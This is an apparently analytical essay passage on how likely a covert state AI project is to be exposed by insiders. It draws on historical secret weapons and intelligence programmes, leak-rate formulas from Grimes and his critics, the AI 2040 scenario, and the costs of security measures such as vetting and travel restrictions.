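Bletchley Park, a country estate north of London, was the centre of British codebreaking during the Second World War. About 9,000 people worked there, three-quarters of them women, and they read a large share of Germany's secret military messages. The British public heard almost nothing about this until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of the decoded messages, published *The Ultra Secret*. Thousands of people had kept the secret for about 30 years after the war, many of them even from their husbands and wives.

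John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. His leak revealed the codebreaking to the Soviet Union, an ally that soon became a rival, but not to Germany or the public. British investigators did not get a full confession from him until 1964.

Several things helped keep the secret. Most of the staff did a narrow job and saw little of the whole, and all had signed a legally enforceable promise of secrecy. When British commanders knew about a convoy from decoded messages, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. The Germans investigated more than once whether someone was reading their messages, and each time decided that their cipher machine, Enigma, was too secure to break. After the war, staff took many of the codebreaking machines apart wire by wire, which left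 little for anyone to discover.

I think the attitude of the staff mattered most. They believed they were helping to win a just war. They had no wrongdoing to report, and no inspector wanted to hear from them. The Manhattan Project's own history attributes the secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting.

A covert AI project would break an agreement, so some of its staff would have a reason to speak out that nobody at Bletchley Park had. But Bletchley is good evidence that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades when they believe their work is a patriotic necessity.

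### Biopreparat and its two defectors

Western governments had some warning about Soviet biological weapons before anyone defected. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected, hidden inside a network that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. Satellites could photograph the network's buildings, but its civilian work provided an innocent explanation for them.

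Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret and raised it privately with the Soviet leadership, which denied having an offensive programme. The public therefore learned little until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Alibek, who reached the United States later that year, knew about much more of the programme than Pasechnik did and confirmed Pasechnik's account of its size. He published *Biohazard*, his account for the general public, in 1999.

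A second witness was valuable because one defector can be mistaken or lying. But the Soviet Union kept the full scale of the programme secret for about 15 years, even though it employed more people than a covert AI project would probably need.

### Iraq before 1991 and until 1995

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. But they missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of which was at a complex they visited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that their agreement with Iraq covered known facilities and gave them little power to search for others. Inspections under similar agreements also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

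After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi defector told the Americans about giant magnetic machines for separating uranium. American engineers had used this method at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and then largely abandoned it, so few Western analysts expected to find it in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of the machines away. The defector had given the inspectors a good idea of what to look for, but they could demand access only because Iraq had lost the war.

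Iraq's biological weapons stayed hidden for another four years. United Nations inspectors eventually noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan five weeks later. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes, and the government evidently expected him to reveal everything. Within two weeks, the government led inspectors to a farm where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages, which it claimed Kamel had hidden. It also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and revealed a rushed 1990 plan to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under inspection. Kamel's defection had prompted much of this disclosure before he gave the inspectors his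 own account.

Kamel also told them that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days. American and British officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid things, but said much less about his claim that the weapons had been destroyed. After the invasion of 2003, American searchers found no stockpiles. Officials can also err by believing a false report. American officials relied heavily on another Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted that he had invented them.

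### Vanunu and Snowden

Mordechai Vanunu and Edward Snowden are among the best-known people to have exposed secret programmes. Each supplied proof and detail about a programme that others had already revealed.

American spy planes photographed the construction of Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1958, and newspapers reported on it in December 1960. Israel said the reactor was for peaceful purposes. A 1964 US intelligence estimate predicted that India would build a bomb but not that Israel would, according to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By 1970 the American press was reporting that officials believed Israel either had the bomb or could quickly assemble one.

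Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of its underground plant to the Sunday Times in 1986. Experts who examined his account thought Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, several times more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the newspaper published the story, and he spent 18 years in prison. Even so, Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

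In December 2005 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, had been monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. A few months later USA Today reported that the NSA was also collecting records of millions of domestic calls. Officials said little, and much of the public lost interest. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

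Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in June 2013. One was a secret court order telling the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The order was harder for the government to dismiss than an anonymous source's account would have been. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years later. A whistleblower in a covert AI project would probably also need documents, since managers could describe almost any data centre as doing permitted work.

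### What outsiders found

In several cases the decisive evidence did not come from a willing insider. A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, and the Soviet government told the United States. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviets, may also have helped them. But nobody on the weapons staff seems to have gone public before March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them.

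The people who worked on the Soviet atomic bomb project kept it secret fairly well, although Wellerstein cites estimates that there were about 600,000 of them. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, which came years earlier than most American analysts had expected. According to Lehman (2016), fallout sampling and related techniques supplied most of the hard data on Soviet nuclear testing during the first decade of the Cold War.

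Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001. American satellites had photographed the building, but analysts did not know what it was. In 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official who was visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the site that September. Syria said it had bought barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital treatment rooms from radiation, but the shipping papers listed a different purpose. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

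It is less clear who found Iran's two enrichment sites. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, citing sources inside the country, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. But American intelligence was apparently already watching the site, and some suspect that another government gave the group its information. The American, British and French leaders exposed the Fordow site in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it existed. Their intelligence agencies had been following it for some time and have not fully explained how they found it.

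It is hard to count how many exposures insiders caused, because some people may get credit for revealing what a satellite or an intercepted message had already shown. Agencies also have good reason to credit a satellite when the real source is a person who would be in danger if identified. In most cases, insiders and technical surveillance probably both contributed. A review in The New York Review of Books of Jeffrey Richelson's history of nuclear spying describes the book's common theme as the need for both agents on the ground and people competent to interpret the evidence.

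### Programmes that nobody found

The table includes only programmes that eventually came to light, so it can't show what share of all secret programmes are exposed. It also leaves out insiders who never talked. Counts of spies have the same problem. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, argues that organisations systematically underestimate these threats because the best spies may never be found. The Manhattan Project's confident internal history is an example of this underestimation.

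The circumstances of exposure were often unusual too. Iraq had lost a war, South Africa's government had decided to give up its weapons, and Alibek left just after the Soviet Union collapsed. If these governments had lasted and kept their policies, the public might still know much less about their programmes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain undiscovered. First, governments build such weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which a secret bomb can't provide. Of the ten countries widely thought to have built one, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. Second, new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid.

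These arguments are much weaker for small programmes that failed, because nobody had anything to boast about. The first argument may not apply to AI either, because a government could use a secret AI system to plan cyberattacks or design weapons without announcing that it had one.

Experts disagree about what may remain undiscovered even in a single country. Two analysts argued in 2009 that Fordow was probably one of many secret sites in Iran. When Iran then announced plans for more enrichment plants, an official at another research group said that taking the announcement seriously was like believing in the tooth fairy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*. A failure to find more sites can't settle the argument, because well-hidden sites would also go unfound.

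### Existence, location and detail

Outsiders usually learn that a programme exists before they learn much about how it works. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He had no source inside the project. For most programmes in the table with a known date, a foreign government had at least a strong suspicion within about six years.

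The location of a large site is also hard to hide, though its purpose may not be obvious. People near Bletchley and Los Alamos could see that something secret was going on. Small sites are easier to hide. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* points out that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and that detectors can pick up their radiation only from about 100 metres or less. It calls human sources the surest way to find such a store. They are probably also the surest way to find a small AI site.

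Detailed information about a secret programme depends most on insiders, and the time it takes to get out varies widely. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested it, but outsiders waited almost three decades for Vanunu's photographs. Insiders can also be wrong. Fuchs knew about an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb that did not work, and the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on it "must have led to the same failure" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Witnesses can also misremember. One witness to a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1955 gave American and British intelligence a date 16 days too late, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

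Inspectors are left with some doubt even when a country cooperates fully. South Africa gave inspectors its production records and a list of the people who had worked on its bombs, and let them interview former managers and workers. The inspectors could still account for its enriched uranium only to within about 25 kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes one bomb requires.

It may be hard to establish even that a covert AI project exists. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs that take up much physical space. Flyorov's method of looking for researchers who have stopped publishing would not help much. If a ban had already stopped researchers everywhere from publishing, nobody would notice that a few had stopped for another reason.

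## Can the chance of exposure be calculated from the number of people?

Past secret programmes differ too much to forecast a covert AI project from any one of them. But a simple formula shows how the number of insiders, the length of the project and the leak rate combine into a chance of exposure, and which of the three matters most.

### The formula

If the leak rate p is 1 in 1,000, an insider has a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret for a year. As long as insiders don't influence each other, the chance that two both keep it is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance that N all keep it is 0.999 to the power N. Each further year multiplies the result by that same amount, so the chance that everyone stays silent for t years is (1 − p) to the power Nt.

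When p is small, this is almost exactly e^(−pNt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

**Chance of at least one leak = 1 − e^(−pNt)**

The product pNt is the expected number of leaks. If it is 0.01, the chance of a leak is about 1%. As it grows, the chance levels off towards 100%, because a second leak can't expose a secret that is already out. People and years are interchangeable in the formula, so 300 people over three years carry the same risk as 900 people over one year.

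The lowest leak rate in the table below comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), the best-known attempt to measure p. The other two rates are round numbers for comparison.

| Leak rate per person per year | 300 people, three years | 5,000 people, three years |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (Grimes) | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | Over 99.9% |

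A team of 300 is close to the middle estimate of how many people would knowingly work on a covert project. The high estimate was 20 times the low one, but the leak rates in the table differ by a factor of almost 250, so the calculated chance of exposure depends mostly on the leak rate, p.

### Where the figure of 4 in a million comes from

Grimes wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He estimated p from three real scandals and assumed that, by the time each came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

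| Scandal | People assumed | Years until exposure | Leak rate, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee, a US government study that left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately used numbers of people that were too high. For PRISM, he counted everyone at the NSA, though he thought far fewer knew about the programme. Spreading one leak over more people lowers each person's estimated chance of leaking, which makes conspirators seem better at keeping secrets. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation would put that chance at about 120 in a million instead of four.

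The rate calculated from the FBI case depends heavily on the start date and on who is counted. Grimes measured from 1992, when a scientist named Frederic Whitehurst began writing hundreds of letters of complaint to his superiors. Measuring from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would lower the rate to 21 in a million. Keeping the 1992 date but counting only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the scandal would raise it to about 4,400 in a million.

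Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. That conclusion doesn't really follow from his lowest leak rate, at which 1,000 people would have only a 4% chance of a leak in ten years, and the chance would take about 170 years to reach 50%. He reached it by treating a 5% chance of exposure as the most a conspiracy could bear. A government that hoped to win a decisive military advantage might accept a much higher risk.

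### The correction and the critics

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in a post titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure rising for a few decades and then falling as the conspirators died. But the curves represent the chance that a secret has come out by a given date, which can't fall because an exposed secret stays exposed.

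That March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for groups whose size changes. The right method is to add up the risk year by year. Grimes's conclusions relied on his results for groups of constant size, which did not change.

The year-by-year method suits a covert AI project because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose a project keeps a staff of 300 but replaces 60 of them each year. After three years, 480 people know the secret. If each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it per year, the chance of exposure over the three years is 69%, compared with 59% if no one is replaced.

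Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one result was more than 50 times the other two. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true but a weak reason to rely on them.

The most thorough critique of Grimes is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Hagen's main objection is that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which probably makes people look more talkative than they are. Hagen also argues that an institution's size is almost no guide to how many of its staff could discover a secret. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so that case was hardly a secret in the usual sense.

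Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who pointed out that none of the three people who exposed these scandals had conspired in them. Whitehurst, for example, reported fraud he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that all three at least worked inside the institutions concerned. For an AI project, N should therefore include people who might stumble on the secret, such as engineers on a neighbouring team, as well as those who officially know it. Hagen doubts that anyone could measure such a number.

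So one error pushes Grimes's rate up and another pushes it down, and nobody knows which is larger. Rough estimates for other programmes don't resolve this. Los Alamos had four known Soviet spies among a few thousand staff in a little over two years, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per person per year. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people for 15 years before its first important defector, a yearly rate of about two or three per million people, although many of them had little to reveal. At Bletchley Park, 30 years of silence would have been very unlikely if the rate of public disclosure had been above about 1 in 80,000 per person per year.

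These figures also measure different things. The Los Alamos rate is for telling a foreign government and the Bletchley rate is for telling the public, and a person may be willing to do the first but not the second.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. This is false, but the error can have little effect on the result. Suppose 270 members of a team of 300 would never talk, and each of the other 30 has a 1 in 100 chance of talking in any year. The expected number of leaks is the same as if all 300 had a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the chance of exposure over three years is still about 59%. In the uneven case, however, a manager who could identify those 30 people and keep them out would eliminate the risk.

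Differences between whole projects matter more. One project may have a loyal staff and another a resentful one, and an outsider can't tell which. Suppose an inspector thinks the three leak rates in the first table are equally likely. For a project of 5,000 people, the inspector should calculate the chance of exposure in three years at each rate and average the three results, which gives 61%. Averaging the rates first and putting that average into the formula gives 99.6%, which is too high because adding staff doesn't raise the chance of exposure much if the whole staff is loyal.

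Leaks also tend to come in clusters. One person's decision to leak may encourage a friend, and a lost war or a missed payday affects everyone at once. All three Tinners, for example, ended up helping the CIA against the Khan network. If the leaks in a project of 300 people always came in threes, a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a third as many occasions for exposure, and the chance of exposure over three years would fall from 59% to 26%. If exposure did happen, though, inspectors would have three witnesses whose accounts they could compare.

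The chance that each person leaks, p, also does not stay fixed. Surveillance may lower it, and harsh management may raise it. Grimes considered conspirators who get rid of one another to protect the secret, and thought the survivors would panic. If half the group disappeared every five years and each survivor became twice as likely to talk, the expected number of leaks would not fall.

The size of the team may also affect p. A leaker would be easy to identify in a team of ten, where everyone knows one another, but could hope to remain anonymous in a team of 1,000. If p rose in proportion to N, doubling the staff would quadruple the expected number of leaks.

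Finally, a leak may have little effect. Grimes assumed that any leak would end the conspiracy, but his own cases suggest otherwise. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm years before Snowden. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included an employee of the Public Health Service sent an editorial condemning the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing happened.

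The formula can allow for this if p is multiplied by the chance that someone with the power to act believes the leak. If only one leak in ten is believed by such a person, a project of 300 people with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 9% chance of effective exposure in three years, instead of 59%. Making inspectors ten times more likely to believe a leak would therefore raise the chance of effective exposure as much as making insiders ten times more likely to talk.

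### What silence is worth

If nobody has reported a covert project, that is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a report would have been if a project existed.

Suppose an inspector starts with a 20% suspicion that a rival has a secret project of 300 people, and thinks such a project would have a 59% chance of exposure within three years. Among 1,000 such rivals, about 200 would have a project, and about 81 of those projects would still be hidden after three years. The other 800 rivals would have nothing to expose, so about 881 would have produced no report. About 9% of those 881 would have a secret project, so if three years pass without a report, her suspicion should fall from 20% to 9%.

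At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the same three years of silence would lower her suspicion only to about 19%. At Grimes's rate, her suspicion would hardly change. If she gave all three rates equal weight, it should fall to about 16%. An official who says that somebody would have talked by now is therefore assuming a fairly high leak rate.

The absence of leaks is stronger evidence against a large project than against a small one. Suppose an inspector separately gives a 10% chance to a project with 300 people and to one with 5,000, and assumes that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year. After three years without a leak, her estimate for the large project falls to about 2%, while her estimate for the small one stays at about 10%.

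An observer can treat silence as evidence about a secret project only if she would have heard about a defection. The public heard little about Biopreparat for more than two years after Vladimir Pasechnik defected, but that silence was no evidence that the program was small or harmless.

A report isn't proof either. Suppose an innocent rival has a 10% chance of being falsely reported over three years, perhaps by someone like Curveball. A single unsupported report should then raise the inspector's suspicion from 20% to about 60%, which is more than enough to justify asking for an inspection but a poor basis for starting a war.

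### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, comes with a model of covert projects. The main reason it gives for expecting such a project to move slowly is a shortage of chips, not of people.

AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a cheat could obtain about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. In the scenario branch with a covert project, the project has about 500,000. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half go to AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power available for research elsewhere.

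The group estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about six times slower. It gives an 80% chance that the slowdown would be between 3.5 and 8 times. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade.

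A slower project also has more time to leak. Over ten years, a project with 300 people would have about a 26% chance of exposure at a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance at 1 in 1,000, and only about a 1% chance at Grimes's rate. Taking chips away from a cheat slows the project, so it may do as much to expose the project as to delay it, unless the leak rate is tiny.

The scenario does not rely only on staff talking. It predicts that by 2040, lie detectors and methods of auditing AI systems without revealing their owners' secrets will make it possible to be very confident that no covert project exists. Even without these tools, it predicts, with less confidence, that a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be exposed. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. If espionage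 meant only insiders talking, a team of 300 would reach a 70% chance of exposure in ten years at a leak rate of about 1 in 2,500 per person per year, which is well within the range consistent with the historical record.

AI Futures Project reports "substantial uncertainty" about this and says that many team members had different intuitions. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

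Models of secret nuclear programmes have a similar weakness. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled a race between tools for hiding a weapons programme and tools for finding one. They gave detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, and offered the result as a way to organise thinking, not as a prediction. They expect concealment to improve steadily as commercial AI improves, and detection to improve in jumps after each crisis. If they are right, a model that assumes a constant chance of detection will overestimate that chance in the years between crises.

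The critic who gave the 70% figure also thought Plan A might have overlooked how quickly chips wear out. If most fail after about five years, as the critic believed, a ten-year project would have to replace its whole stock in secret, and each purchase would be another chance to get caught.

The critic would prefer that the two governments dismantle the chip industry. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would then matter more. A hidden project with 100,000 chips gains little under Plan A because legal AI keeps improving, but it might slowly overtake everyone under a complete halt.

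Other critics doubt that detection would lead to action. Plan A describes a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail. But an essay by Algorism points out that in Plan A's own accounts of how the plan could go wrong, the monitoring works and the people in charge explain the warning away. Better sensors would not solve this problem, which also arises when a leak goes unheard.

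The agreement might also end before the covert project does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's own estimates of a 3% to 15% chance that Plan A happens at all and a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A cheat might therefore need to keep the secret only until the agreement fails, which could be well before the project produces anything significant.

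## What does it cost a project to keep its people silent?

Managers of a secret project can reduce leaks by vetting recruits, telling them less, housing them somewhere remote, watching them, barring them from travel and threatening them with prison. Each measure slows the work, drives away good people or attracts attention, and some do all three.

Delay can also cancel out the benefit of stricter rules. The team of 300 in the earlier example had a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 59% chance of exposure over three years. If stricter rules halved the leak rate but stretched the work to four and a half years, the chance would fall only to 49%. If the work took six years, the chance would be back at 59%.

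### Vetting

The FBI checked every Manhattan Project worker for a criminal record or suspicious connections, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. A check could take several weeks. Agents sometimes questioned relatives and past employers, who could then guess that someone they knew was starting sensitive work. Such enquiries were unremarkable in wartime, but a government that denied having a secret AI project would need a cover story for them.

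The checks also missed some of the people they were most meant to catch. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes George Koval, an American whom Soviet intelligence recruited while he was living in the Soviet Union, yet who became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge in 1944. The Americans relied on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs.

Strict vetting could deprive an American AI project of a lot of talent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories, and treats this as a serious risk. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. But nationality is a crude test, since three of the four known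 Soviet spies at Los Alamos were native New Yorkers.

### Compartmentalisation and the Los Alamos exception

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in his memoirs that compartmentalisation made people more efficient as well as more discreet. He may have been right about routine work. Kenneth Nichols, his deputy, recalled a contest at Oak Ridge in which young women who did not know what their machines were for produced more enriched uranium than a team of scientists, who kept stopping to investigate small faults.

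British physicists before the war had believed that secrecy would hold science back and corrupt it, because nobody outside could criticise the work (Physics Today, 1976). Research was an exception at Los Alamos, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings for scientists from different groups to discuss their problems. Only white-badge holders could attend, and most construction workers and junior engineers had red or blue badges. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that Groves regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many parts of the project, which may be why he could tolerate an exception for them.

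In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy had slowed a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos, who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. They also began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision. Feynman had taken charge of the group as well, so learning the purpose probably doesn't account for the whole increase, and he was recalling the events 30 years later.

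Compartmentalisation was also dangerous. Feynman said that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them how one could start. The army let him explain the physics only after Oppenheimer refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless it did. Engineers who don't know what a new AI model can do could make similar mistakes with it.

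The exception at Los Alamos also helped the Soviet Union, because it let Fuchs attend the meetings, where he learned about much more than his own calculations. But a stricter rule would not have stopped everyone, because some jobs require access to many compartments. Koval's work on radiation safety took him around much of Oak Ridge, and Edward Snowden had been a systems administrator. An AI project would need people in similar positions to keep its chips running.

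### How much did secrecy slow the bomb?

Nobody seems to have measured the delay that secrecy causes. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had led the campaign for secrecy in 1939 and 1940, told Congress in 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people who each had half of an answer could not share what they knew. He was on bad terms with Groves, the project's director, and nobody can test his estimate.

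An earlier delay is easier to document, though poor management caused at least part of it. In 1941 Britain sent the United States a report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee on uranium, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, nobody discovered the mistake until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew over to ask why Britain had received no reply.

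Secrecy also saved time. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how secrecy constantly irritated the scientists but helped Groves, who could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven methods with little political argument. A covert AI project would have some of the same freedom, since it would have no shareholders or customers to satisfy.

### Isolated sites and closed cities

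Groves put his main sites in remote places, partly for secrecy. Living and working conditions there were poor, which helps to explain the rapid turnover. Ord's estimate of 220,000 person-years of labour implies that the average worker stayed for little more than five months. Most workers knew too little for their leaving to endanger secrecy much. In an AI project, more of the staff would understand the work, so such turnover would be a serious risk.

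Some people would not move to a remote site. Isidor Rabi, one of the best physicists in the country, turned down a post at Los Alamos and visited as a consultant instead. This was one of the few exceptions Groves allowed to his rules on isolation.

The early Soviet bomb project was relaxed about secrecy by comparison. Its main laboratory was in Moscow, and when the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit, local children directed him to the place "where they’re making the atomic bomb". Ord suggests that the Soviet Union had less to fear from spies because it was behind.

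From 1946 the Soviet government also built closed cities, eventually including ten for nuclear work. They did not appear on public maps, and outsiders needed a permit to enter. In the first years, many residents could not leave even for a holiday. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes how residents of one of these cities, Ozersk, got better housing, wages and food in return than most Soviet citizens had. The state was paying to support a whole city in exchange for silence, and the arrangement worked fairly well. Many residents still wanted to keep the fences after the Soviet Union collapsed.

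A government can control the people inside a closed city, but the city is hard to hide from above. An American spy plane photographed the nuclear complex near Tomsk in 1957. An AI project might need only a few guarded buildings, but keeping several hundred researchers and their families happy there for years would be expensive.

Secrecy also seems to have caused resentment. Bukharin and Karpyuk argue in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* that the secrecy and isolation of those years provoked real but hidden opposition among Soviet scientists. *S.I. Vavilov's manuscript letter to Stalin*, published in 2000, shows that even the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences felt the need to propose criteria for deciding which physics should be secret.

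### Watching the staff

A project needs extra people to watch its staff. The army's agents on the Manhattan Project posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Censors read all the mail at Los Alamos. They questioned Feynman about the coded puzzles he exchanged with his wife and asked him to stop. Many veterans later accepted that censorship had been necessary, though it had annoyed everyone at the time.

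Guards and censors don't need to know exactly what they are protecting, but they know that something is there. Adding 30 of them to a team of 300 means 10% more people who might talk.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A month later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

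The controls have since spread. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the state considered them strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers at these companies were being asked to give their passports to their employers.

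China's new border rules took effect on 15 September. If a citizen commits a crime abroad that endangers national security, the government may bar them from leaving China again for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It can also bar people from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about.

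Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the story, the requirement is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction.

Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and none of it is evidence of a covert project. The declared aim is to protect technology that Chinese companies are developing legally. But the same controls would make it harder for an insider to defect. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat during a trip to Paris. An engineer whose children cannot travel with her has a strong reason to come home.

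China could also lose some of its future experts because of the policy. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) reports Bloomberg's suggestion that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate. Those who leave before they are important enough to restrict will take less knowledge with them, but they may never return.

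### Tighter security in American laboratories

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness that thousands of people had access to AI companies' most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or compartmentalisation. He thought that only dozens needed to know in detail how a given breakthrough worked. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

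Some companies have since become stricter. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms, kept much of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks, and limited sensitive projects to staff on an approved list. While the company was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was on the list before discussing it in a shared office. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Restricting conversations about methods slows research more than controls on the weights, which probably slow it little because few researchers need to handle the weights directly.

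Aschenbrenner argued that security would be worth a 10% slowdown, a figure he used as an illustration. One company might lose ground to its competitors, but the country would gain, because advancing slightly more slowly is better than having rivals steal its lead at once. A slowdown of that size would stretch a three-year covert project to three years and four months, so security measures would reduce its chance of exposure only if they cut the leak rate by more than a tenth.

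The same measures can stop staff from talking to their own government. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of doing so. That is one person's account, but a rule against talking to outsiders hinders whistleblowers as well as spies.

### When silence gives a project away

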